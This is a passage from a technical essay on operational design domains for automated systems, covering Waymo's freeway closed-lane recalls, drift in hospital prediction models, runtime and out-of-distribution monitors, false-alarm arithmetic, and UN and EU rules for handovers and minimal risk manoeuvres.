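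### Freeways with closed lanes

The same ODD statement includes freeways and all speed limits. Waymo had driven on California's freeways for years before it began offering public rides there in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. But a freeway lane that was safe at 65 mph in the afternoon can have a road crew working in it by evening.

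In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into lanes closed for roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one case in Phoenix on 11 April and five more there on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

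Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 of them. The updated software recognises roadworks better, gives them a higher priority and slows down if the car may have entered them. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without collisions or injuries, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes the two events the DMV singled out. On 5 November three cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and on 6 November a car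 tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, and the company then withdrew them from freeways everywhere. Waymo also issued another recall, covering 4,488 cars. Hale (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, that there was still no final fix. Until there is one, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

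The June filing lists 13 entries into closed roadworks over 38 days in the spring. The later one lists 11 over 40 days, after Waymo had updated every affected car, so the update clearly did not solve the problem. The fleet had grown by about 16% in the meantime, and it is impossible to tell whether the update reduced the rate without the number of freeway miles in each period. Given these numbers, it is hard to accept Waymo's description of the November episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

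The entries also came in groups, including five in one day in Phoenix and seven in one day in the Bay Area. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at the same set of cones, so seven such entries are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

Whether these cars had left their ODD depends on how one describes the situation. If they were driving in a closed lane among road workers, they were outside the ODD and failed to detect that they were leaving it, since no manufacturer would claim to have designed a taxi for those conditions. But they were also driving on a freeway with one lane closed, which is a normal part of freeway driving. Under ISO's rules, an ODD that includes freeways without qualification also includes freeways with roadworks, so a car that drives through the cones has made a driving error inside its ODD, much like running a red light.

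The second description fits better. The car was on an approved freeway, inside its ODD, when it made the mistake. The closed lane may be outside the ODD, but the car entered it only because of that mistake.

If the entries happened inside the ODD, they count against the claim that a company's cars can drive on freeways unsupervised. If they happened outside it, the company could leave them out when it calculates how reliably its cars drive on freeways, which would make the record look better than it should.

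The distinction also changes what the company has to do. A car that leaves its ODD needs to detect the exit and reach a safe stop, while one that fails inside its ODD needs to drive better, and until it does, the evidence doesn't support an ODD that wide. The DMV in effect took the second view. It found that driverless freeway operation as a whole was an "imminent hazard to public safety" and stopped allowing it, rather than asking Waymo only for a better way of stopping in closed lanes. It wants proof that the cars can handle roadworks and emergency scenes before it lets them back on freeways.

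The cars are not necessarily worse than human drivers on freeways overall. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles, and people drive into closed lanes too. But an average over all driving is a poor measure of the risk to someone working behind the cones, who is exposed to the one kind of error the cars may be unusually prone to.

A better definition would have prevented some of the entries. The Phoenix roadworks were planned, so Waymo could have marked them on its maps and kept the cars away. Unplanned closures require a better monitor, because a car cannot apply the condition "freeways without closed lanes" if it cannot recognise a closed lane. Where the software recognised the cones but prioritised another hazard, enforcement failed because a competing goal overrode the limit.

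The other November recall is simpler. It covers the same 4,488 cars, which could fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Waymo had already fixed the software when it filed the notice. An officer may direct traffic on any street, so a city taxi's ODD cannot sensibly exclude hand signals, and the only remedy is to make the cars obey them.

### Hospital data that drift

Changes in a hospital can be harder to notice than a closed lane on a road, because each patient or scan may look normal on its own. A hospital may replace its scanners, record the same test under a new code or start seeing patients with a new disease, while the software keeps producing results in the same format.

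The best-known example is a program that hospitals use to identify patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The program, used in many US hospitals, comes from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. It continually scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. It has little authority, because a nurse or doctor decides how to respond. Too many alerts are still dangerous, because responding to false ones leaves staff less time for other patients and may lead them to start ignoring alerts.

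Wong, Cao and colleagues counted sepsis model alerts as the pandemic began (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2021). Hospitals were postponing planned operations, and the number of patients fell by 35%. Daily alerts nevertheless rose by 43%, and the share of patients who triggered one on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

Some of the extra alerts may have been justified. Patients admitted for planned operations are usually healthier than emergency patients, so the remaining patients were probably sicker on average. This change of mix would have raised the alert rate even if the program had been working perfectly. But COVID-19 also causes fever and rapid breathing, so these signs were a less reliable guide to bacterial sepsis than they had been in the data used to develop the program. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021),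 in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the program off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

A better definition would have helped little here, because nobody could have excluded COVID-19 before it existed, and staff can apply a condition such as "not during an outbreak of a new disease" only once they know there is an outbreak. A simple monitor would have helped more. A hospital that plotted the daily share of patients with an alert would have seen it double, and could have asked why before its staff lost patience. Michigan's staff had the advantage that the failure produced extra alerts, which made it easy to notice. If the new disease had made alerts rarer instead, fewer people would have complained, and patients with sepsis could have gone unnoticed.

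When record-keeping changes, whether a system is still within its validated conditions depends more on how those conditions are defined. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital that changed its record system in 2008. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. After the change, the AUROC of one model that predicted deaths fell by 0.29, enough to turn a good predictor into one little better than chance. The patients had not suddenly changed, but the new system stored the same measurements under different labels, so the model no longer received much of the data it relied on.

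When the researchers grouped the labels into medical concepts, such as heart rate, the drop was only 0.06. A hospital could also name the record system as a condition of use, as IDx-DR's intended-use statement does with the camera. The changeover would then count as an exit from the model's validated conditions, and somebody would have to retest the model before using it again. This kind of drift is the easiest to catch because the hospital causes it and knows the date in advance.

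In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted deaths, using the records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. They found harmful shifts linked to the patients' demographics, the type of hospital, where patients were admitted from and which laboratory tests they had. During the pandemic, a model that the researchers updated whenever their monitor detected a shift did better than one they left alone.

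Their monitor compares incoming data with earlier data, so it does not need to know which patients died. A hospital may learn that only weeks after the prediction. However, the researchers worked with stored records, so they showed only that a hospital could have caught the drift. Catching it on a busy ward and persuading someone to act is harder. The comparison also needs many patients. A 70-year-old with a fever in March 2020 met every condition for the sepsis program, as a similar patient had a year earlier, and no check on that one patient would have shown that the program had become less reliable.

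## Detecting that conditions have left the envelope

A limit on a system's authority is of little use unless someone or something notices when the system crosses it. A runtime monitor is a component that checks for this during operation. Runtime monitors matter most in unsupervised systems, where no driver or doctor is present to notice a problem.

### Three kinds of monitor

Researchers in safety engineering and machine learning developed their monitors largely separately. Dario and colleagues sort them into three kinds:

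- An ODD monitor checks whether the stated conditions hold. It compares measurements such as position, speed and rainfall with the limits in the operational design domain.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks whether an input, such as a camera image, resembles the model's training data.
- An output check looks for signs that the model's answer is wrong, such as low confidence or an object that appears in one image and is missing from the next.

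The airport shuttle's ODD limits it to mapped roads, low speed, light rain and daylight. It could encounter problems that only one of these monitors would detect. Suppose it takes a wrong turn onto a service road missing from its approved map. The road looks like the airport's other roads, so the camera images are ordinary and the software detects objects as well as usual. Only the ODD monitor raises an alarm, because it compares the shuttle's position with the map.

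The ODD monitor would miss smoke from a grass fire because none of the four conditions covers it, and the object-detection model may confidently report an empty road. An out-of-distribution detector could catch the smoke because it makes the images paler and lower in contrast than the training images. The detector could also catch some hardware faults, such as the blurred cameras and worn, vibrating sensor mountings that Hodge and colleagues mention.

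On a clear day, the model might detect a pedestrian in a dark coat, miss her in the next image and detect her again in the one after. The conditions are permitted and the images are ordinary, but a check that compares successive outputs would catch the error, because a person cannot disappear for a tenth of a second.

ODD monitors are the easiest monitors to verify because most follow written rules that engineers can test one by one. A detector that learns from data is harder to verify. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural-network detectors for this reason. Such a detector would need its own training, its own safety evidence and, in a safety-focused design, its own ODD, which would also need monitoring.

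### How an out-of-distribution score works

One common score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the training data while allowing for how much those data normally vary. Researchers have used it to detect unfamiliar inputs since 2018, and new methods such as *MahaVar* (2026) still build on it. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the calculation for a model that sorts images into classes, such as "pedestrian" and "vehicle":

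1. Run the training images through the model and record the numbers in the layer just before the output. These numbers, called features, are the model's internal summary of an image. One model that Müller and Hein tested has 1,024 of them.
2. Average the features of the training images in each class to find the centre of that class.
3. Calculate a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies around the class centres and which features vary together. All classes share one matrix.
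4. Run the new image through the model and calculate its distance from each class centre.
5. Keep the smallest distance, since a familiar image should be close to at least one class.
6. Flag the image if this distance is above a threshold.

If x is the new image's features, μ the centre of a class and Σ the covariance matrix, the distance is:

d = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For example, suppose a model has only two features, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 4. The pedestrian class is centred at (2, 8) and the vehicle class at (9, 3). The distance is then the squared difference in the first feature plus a quarter of the squared difference in the second.

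| New image | Distance to pedestrians | Distance to vehicles | Smallest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 11) | 0 + 9/4 = 2.25 | 49 + 64/4 = 65 | 2.25 |
| (5, 8) | 9 + 0 = 9 | 16 + 25/4 = 22.25 | 9 |

Both images differ from the pedestrian centre by three units. If the features follow a bell curve, about 95% of normal images have a distance below 6. With 6 as the threshold, the image at (2, 11) passes and the one at (5, 8) fails, because the first feature rarely varies by three units.

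Researchers usually compare detectors at the threshold that lets 95% of normal inputs pass. This would be a poor setting for a vehicle, because at ten images a second, rejecting 5% of normal images raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. A looser threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more unfamiliar images through.

Even at the 95% setting, the score can miss many unfamiliar images. When Müller and Hein tested it on a set of them with two strong image classifiers, it missed 58.2% with one and 31.3% with the other, even though the classifier with the higher miss rate was more accurate on familiar images. The calculation assumes that the features of every class follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, which was far from true for that classifier. Images with small feature values overall tended to pass, whatever they showed. This helps explain why plain black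 images often get through, which is worrying because a covered camera might produce one.

To remedy this, Müller and Hein rescale each image's features to the same length before calculating anything. Rescaling improved detection consistently across 44 models, but the best model still missed 18.4% of the unfamiliar images.

### What no detector can promise

Better statistics can't fully solve the problem if the model's features lack the necessary information. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The model had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

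Li and colleagues tested whether a better score could help by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never has this advantage, because nobody knows in advance what it will encounter. Even so, the classifier could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images in the harder sets.

Scores based on the model's confidence also cannot detect an unfamiliar image that produces a confident answer, as *CORE* (2026) points out. They can flag familiar images that are merely ambiguous, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. For safety, though, an ambiguous image may well be worth flagging, since the model is more likely to get it wrong. Dario and colleagues avoid the dispute by classing any method that uses the model's features or confidence, including the Mahalanobis score, as an output check. They would judge such a method by how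 many of the model's errors it catches.

Detection also has mathematical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can learn to detect unfamiliar ones in every setting. One obstacle is overlap, where the same image could belong to either group, but some of their impossibility results hold even without it. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

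Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Without further assumptions, detection can be impossible however many examples the algorithm gets, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between them.

Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than some known amount. A detector can then accept anything within that amount of a training example and reject everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will raise fewer false alarms with more training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work as well as they do because real data and benchmarks often have helpful properties of this kind.

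For the shuttle, thick smoke may differ enough from everything in the training images for a detector to work well. Thin smoke is harder to detect because it shades gradually into ordinary haze.

### Three monitors in a simulated landing

Dario and colleagues compared the three kinds of monitor on one task, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small object-detection model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as correct only if the model's box closely matched the runway's position.

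The monitors were deliberately simple. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with the limits for a normal approach. The ODD also required clear daylight, which the monitor could not check because the images came with no weather data. The out-of-distribution detector measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejected images with extreme values. The output check compared the numbers in the model's last layer with those from correct detections in training.

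| Monitors in use | Errors caught (% of all images) | Errors missed (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD monitor | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Output check | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors mostly caught different errors. Together they caught errors on 9.7% of all images, compared with 12.7% if there had been no overlap. This was nearly half of the model's errors, but the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images to catch them. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 8.2% of all images. The model was wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors, only slightly better than its 20.2% error rate without monitoring.

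Only the output check was clearly better than chance. The model was wrong on 38% of the images this check rejected, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the out-of-distribution detector. This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, because an image from outside the approach limits is outside the conditions the designers intended for the model. There is good reason to reject such an image even when the model's answer is right.

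The out-of-distribution detector did much better in a second experiment, in which Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the test images. The aircraft's recorded position did not change, so the ODD monitor could not have detected these changes. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The out-of-distribution detector rejected every image, while the output check caught errors on only 4.7% of them.

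The detector was also poor at telling the model's errors from its correct answers. With the lightest noise, it rejected 99.8% of images, although the model still got 68.1% of them right. It also missed most of the errors the model made under moderate frosted-glass blur, presumably because the blur hardly changes an image's brightness or the other properties the detector measured.

Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good images for safety-critical use. Better monitors exist, and an aircraft takes many images during a landing, so losing some may not matter. But the experiment shows that a system can lose many good images if it uses several weak monitors and rejects whatever any of them flags.

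Engineers can instead merge the evidence into one score. For the self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine measurements of fog, rain and light with the model's own uncertainty in a Bayesian network, which represents how probabilities depend on one another. Thick fog can then lower the score even when the model is confident, but only if the car's sensors have measured the fog correctly.

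### Recognising the listed conditions

An ODD monitor is limited by what it can measure. Satellite positioning can show which road a vehicle is on, but no simple sensor detects a faded lane marking or a sign hidden by leaves. Training a separate model for each such condition would take a great deal of work.

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), Ünal (Volkswagen), Dierend and colleagues tested whether general-purpose vision-language models, which accept both images and text, could identify operating conditions without extra training. They collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 attributes, covering signs, road markings, scenery, weather and other conditions that can cause trouble, such as poor legibility. They measured recall, the share of photographs in which the model named the right attribute.

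Recall depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a recall of 0.40 when given a plain list of all 232 attributes. Recall rose to 0.73 when the task was split among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, each told to reason step by step. It was only 0.22 when the model had to identify the type of road first and then choose from the attributes likely to occur there, a procedure in which a mistake about the road could rule out the right answer.

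Using the best instructions, the researchers then compared four models:

| Model | Overall recall | Recall for weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a vehicle's own ODD monitor, because a missed condition could let the system switch on where it is unsafe. They find offline uses more promising, such as auditing a route before a service starts, when people can catch the mistakes. The best instructions also use more than 24,000 tokens (small pieces of text) for each photograph, which would be a heavy computing load for a vehicle that has to keep checking.

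Results on the road could be worse, since the researchers chose photographs that show each attribute clearly, mostly in daylight. But all four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The main test did not measure false alarms, because each photograph had only one label even if it showed several attributes. A second test measured them on a public set of street images with broader categories. Gemini found 97.7% of the labelled objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 18% of its detections were wrong.

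### Conditions a vehicle cannot sense

A vehicle needs information from elsewhere to identify some conditions, however good its recognition is. Its sensors cannot detect a fog bank beyond the next hill or a lane closure scheduled for 9 p.m., and black ice directly ahead may look like wet asphalt.

Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness*, studied how Europe's road authorities could supply vehicles with information about ODD attributes. They argue that measuring every attribute on board may be impractical because of the cost and engineering. In their examples of bad weather, roadworks, traffic jams and tunnels, the vehicle receives information about a condition further along the road and then assesses the situation itself, so traffic managers would not switch the automation on or off.

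A vehicle can route around a closed tunnel if it receives notice of the closure before setting out, but it has few options left if it detects the closure only at the entrance. Maps can give plenty of notice of permanent features, and the NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) promotes map data matched to a vehicle's planned path for this purpose. Roadworks and weather need more frequent updates.

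Road operators also have to know what to report, but they have limited knowledge of the various ODD specifications, according to CORDIS's *Advanced tools to ensuring seamless, secure and user-centric mobility*, a page about an EU-funded research project. Vreeswijk and colleagues add that people regularly overestimate or underestimate what automated vehicles can do because manufacturers publish so little. An operator might therefore issue a general snow warning when a vehicle's limit depends on how heavily the snow is falling.

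Outside information can also arrive too late, as it did in the Atlanta floods. When there is no warning, the road may be clear, nobody may have reported the problem yet, or the vehicle may have lost its data connection. A cautious design would give each report an expiry time and treat the condition as unknown once that time has passed. For example, if the shuttle has received no weather data for an hour, it should stop relying on the last report of a dry road.

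### A safety argument for automated lorries

Recognising a condition is only part of detecting an exit from the ODD. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) sets out the remaining steps for automated lorries that drive between logistics centres. The steps are part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The lorries' ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall.

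The main claim is that a lorry does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three narrower claims support it:

1. The lorry classifies the relevant conditions correctly, including the type of road and the snowfall.
2. It recognises when these conditions amount to an ODD exit.
3. The exit triggers a manoeuvre that brings the lorry to a safe stop.

The main claim is false if any of these is false. If each step works in 99% of exits and the failures are independent, the whole sequence works in about 97%. The right fix depends on which one is false. Better sensors may help a lorry that mistakes heavy snow for light snow, but they would not have stopped the Waymo car in San Antonio, which had already detected the water.

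An argument can easily leave out a step. In the lorry example, the general template lacks the claim that an exit triggers the manoeuvre. Loba and colleagues add this claim when they adapt the template to the lorry, and suggest that such an omission means the template needs improving.

Loba and colleagues also propose ways to check the argument after the lorries enter service, such as tracking how often the lorries fail to detect snowfall. If this rate is too high, the manufacturer might change the sensors, narrow the ODD, or decide that the original limit on the rate was wrong. Loba and colleagues report no field data for this indicator.

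The missed-snowfall rate would be hard to measure from the lorries' own records, because a lorry that fails to detect heavy snow records no heavy snow. The company would need another source, such as roadside weather stations. Measuring the rate would also take a long time. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, 60 separate heavy snowfalls without a miss would show only that the rate is probably below 5%.

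An undetected exit from the ODD may have no immediate effect. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle that can still drive normally outside its ODD but has lost the ability to stop itself safely. If something then goes wrong, the vehicle may stop safely only by chance.

The same paper warns that a vehicle near a limit could cross it many times without detecting the crossings. Even with a perfect monitor, if the shuttle's limit is 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour and the rain varies between 2.4 and 2.6, the shuttle will keep leaving and re-entering its ODD. A common engineering remedy is to use two thresholds. The shuttle might count as outside its ODD above 2.5 millimetres an hour, but as inside again only after the rain has stayed below 2 for several minutes.

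### Rare exits and false alarms

A monitor that rarely misses an ODD exit can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose engineers divide 278 hours of driving into 100,000 ten-second intervals, and the vehicle is outside its ODD in 100 of them. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those 100 intervals and in 1% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the ODD | 95 | 5 | 100 |
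| Inside the ODD | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The monitor misses only five exits, but just 95 of its 1,094 alarms are true, or about 9%. A false alarm occurs roughly every 17 minutes. In general, if p is the share of intervals outside the ODD, s is the share of exits detected and f is the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are true = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

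When exits are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Even if a monitor caught all 100 exits, only 9% of its alarms would still be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the usual setting in research on out-of-distribution detectors, would lower it to 2%.

False alarms can also be dangerous. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false alarm can trigger an unnecessary stop or shutdown of the automation, which is a hazard in dense traffic. If the alarm goes to a person instead, someone who gets ten false alarms for every true one will soon learn to ignore it.

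An engineer could require two monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If their errors were independent, two monitors like this one would jointly detect 90 of the 100 exits and leave only about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so about 90% of alarms would be true. But two cameras in the same fog are likely to make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. Requiring agreement also works badly with an ODD monitor and an out-of-distribution detector, because each is there to catch problems the other can't detect.

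Waiting for several alarms in a row also removes many false ones, but it delays the response. The delay might be acceptable for slowly thickening fog but not for a flooded road 50 metres ahead.

Outside information helps by showing when an exit is more likely. Suppose weather warnings cover 2,000 of the 100,000 intervals, including 90 of the 100 exits. If the vehicle acted on the monitor's alarms only during a warning, it would respond to about 86 true alarms and 19 false ones, so 82% would be true. However, it would miss about 15 exits instead of five, because ten happen without a warning. A better compromise might be to keep the monitor active all the time but require stronger evidence when there is no warning.

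### Single patients and whole populations

In medicine, a check on one patient's data can catch a problem before anyone acts on the result. IDx-DR's image-quality algorithm does this when it rejects a blurred photograph. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports tests of such checks on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The Mahalanobis score did better than similar methods at detecting recordings with shuffled channels, a changed sampling rate or a different electrical reference. In a hospital, channels could be shuffled if someone plugged the electrodes into the wrong sockets. If the check catches this at once, staff can repeat the recording while the patient is still there.

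Checks on individual patients would not have revealed the sepsis program's problem during the pandemic, and they can miss slower changes too. Suppose the lamp in a clinic's eye camera fades over a year. Every photograph still passes the quality check, but signs of disease become fainter and the screening program misses more of them. The clinic has to monitor its patients as a group to notice this.

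The quickest method is to track data that are available immediately, such as the average brightness of the photographs or the share of patients the program refers to a specialist. Even this takes time. Suppose the program normally refers 20% of patients and the fading lamp reduces this to 15%. In a group of 256 patients, chance alone typically moves the share by about 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points would begin to stand out. A clinic that screens ten patients each working day would need about five weeks to screen that many. The clinic still wouldn't know the cause, since a run of healthier patients would produce the same drop.

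To measure accuracy directly, the clinic needs to know which patients really had the disease. A patient with a positive result may see a specialist within weeks, so the clinic discovers false alarms fairly soon. But patients with negative results are not due back for 12 months and may not return at all, so the missed cases caused by the fading lamp take longer to discover.

The clinic could find them sooner by sending a random sample of the patients the program clears to a specialist. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease, and the program's sensitivity falls from 87% to 77% while its specificity stays at 90%. The share of cleared patients who have the disease rises from 1.6% to 2.8%. Distinguishing these figures as clearly as in the referral example would require specialists to examine about 450 cleared patients. A clinic that bought the program because specialists were scarce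 would find this hard to arrange.

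## Refusing, handing over and stopping at the limits

The table lists the possible responses when a system reaches the limits of its envelope, from those that take away the least authority to those that take away the most.

| Response | What happens | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | The system alerts the user and keeps working | A user who notices and acts |
| Refusal to activate | The system will not switch on | Checking the conditions correctly before the start |
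| Reduced speed or function | The system keeps working under tighter limits | Evidence that it is safe under those limits |
| Transition demand | The system asks the person on board to take over | A person who is ready to drive |
| Remote assistance | The system asks a person elsewhere for a decision | A working data connection |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The vehicle stops itself in the safest place it can reach | The ability to stop safely in the current conditions |
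| Fleet-wide pause | The operator withdraws every vehicle | Someone who recognises a problem that affects them all |

A warning leaves the system's authority unchanged, but a fleet-wide pause removes it from every vehicle, including those that have had no problem.

### Limits in the manual and limits in the software

Some limits exist only as instructions to a person. Tesla's original limit on where drivers could use Autosteer was one example, and most of the conditions in a medical device's intended-use statement are others. The UN regulation on driver assistance, as published by EUR-Lex, keeps the driver responsible even when the system is working within its boundaries.

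The rules are much stricter for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), such a system may switch on only if all of these conditions hold:

- The driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over.
- The system has passed its self-check and has no fault that affects its safe operation, and its data recorder is working.
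- The weather and the road allow the system to operate.
- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

If any condition stops holding, the system must normally ask the driver to take over at once. The conditions in effect cover the driver too, so unbuckling the seat belt on a clear, dry motorway triggers a transition demand even though nothing outside the car has changed.

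The system must also check that the driver is available, based on at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Without them, it must warn the driver immediately, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. This escalation matters because a driver could easily ignore a warning alone.

The original version of *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) requires the car to show the driver when it has refused to activate the system, but does not require it to give the reason. Giving one would probably help, since a driver who sees only that the system is unavailable may assume it is faulty and keep trying.

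### Refusing to start and slowing down

Refusal is usually the safest response because a person is already driving or the vehicle is parked. The main drawback is a lost or delayed trip. Geofencing is the simplest form of refusal, since the software only has to compare the vehicle's position with a map. A geofence also helps once the vehicle is moving, because the software can calculate the distance to the boundary and prepare for it.

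Slowing down can bring a vehicle back inside its limits. If the airport shuttle's top permitted speed is lower in light rain than in dry weather, it can slow to that speed when a shower begins and keep driving with full authority.

The same approach works when a vehicle cannot see as far as usual. Suppose fog reduces a car's detection range to 60 metres, the car takes half a second to react, and it brakes at 4 m/s². If v is its speed in metres a second, it can stop within the distance it can see only if:

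0.5v + v² ÷ 8 ≤ 60

The highest speed that satisfies this is 20 metres a second, or 72 km/h. Under the UN lane-keeping rules, the system similarly sets a maximum operational speed according to the weather and the state of its sensors.

A vehicle may also lose a function. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) distinguish three policies for driving after a fault: drive normally, drive with reduced capability, or only perform the stopping manoeuvre. The policy determines which equipment must still work after the fault. A lorry that will finish its journey slowly on a motorway needs more working sensors than one that will only pull onto the hard shoulder. Ferreira and Fallahi tested their method on a hypothetical vehicle, so their results don't show which equipment a real lorry could do without.

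Slowing down does not solve problems that have little to do with speed. A car that enters a closed lane at 20 km/h is still among road workers. Slowing down on a fast road can also create a hazard for the traffic behind.

### What EU law requires of driverless vehicles

In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Section 3 of its Annex II covers what happens at the edge of the ODD. The manufacturer sets the conditions, and the automated driving system must then do four things:

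1. Recognise its ODD conditions and their boundaries, and determine whether it may activate. The conditions include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings, the type of road and, where relevant, the geographical area.
2. Detect when one or more conditions do not hold, and respond.
3. Anticipate exits from the ODD.
4. On reaching the boundary, perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and warn the on-board or remote operator if there is one.

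Section 3 gives no figure for how early the vehicle must anticipate an exit or how accurately it must measure the rain. A vehicle also cannot anticipate every exit, since some conditions, such as smoke, can appear with little warning.

During the manoeuvre, the vehicle must come to a full stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless there has been a severe failure, and it must signal to passengers and other road users that it intends to stop. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

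These vehicles cannot hand over control to a driver while moving. Some have a driver's seat and a manual mode, but they may switch modes only at a standstill. A remote operator may not drive them either. The operator can confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes or, after a minimal risk manoeuvre, ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking. It extended this category beyond predefined parking facilities and added technical requirements for it. This was a step towards letting manufacturers sell such vehicles in unlimited numbers, instead of at most 1,500 of each type a year. The amendment did not change Annex II, so the four duties at the boundary still apply.

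### Ten seconds' notice

A Level 3 car can hand over to the driver while moving. Under the UN lane-keeping rules, how much notice it must give depends on whether the event that requires the handover is planned. For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, the takeover demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, the demand must come as soon as the system detects it.

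The system keeps driving during the takeover demand and may slow down. It must switch off any film or game on the car's own screens as soon as the demand begins, and make the warning stronger within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand began. It may start the manoeuvre earlier only if the system or the car has a severe failure.

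The necessary distance is easy to calculate. If v is the speed, t the takeover period and a the braking rate:

distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

The regulation's maximum speed is 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second. At that speed, the car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², or 524 metres in total. To stop before a planned event, the system must therefore identify it more than half a kilometre ahead. If the car slows steadily from 130 to 80 km/h during the ten-second demand and then brakes to a stop at the same 4 m/s², the total falls to about 353 metres.

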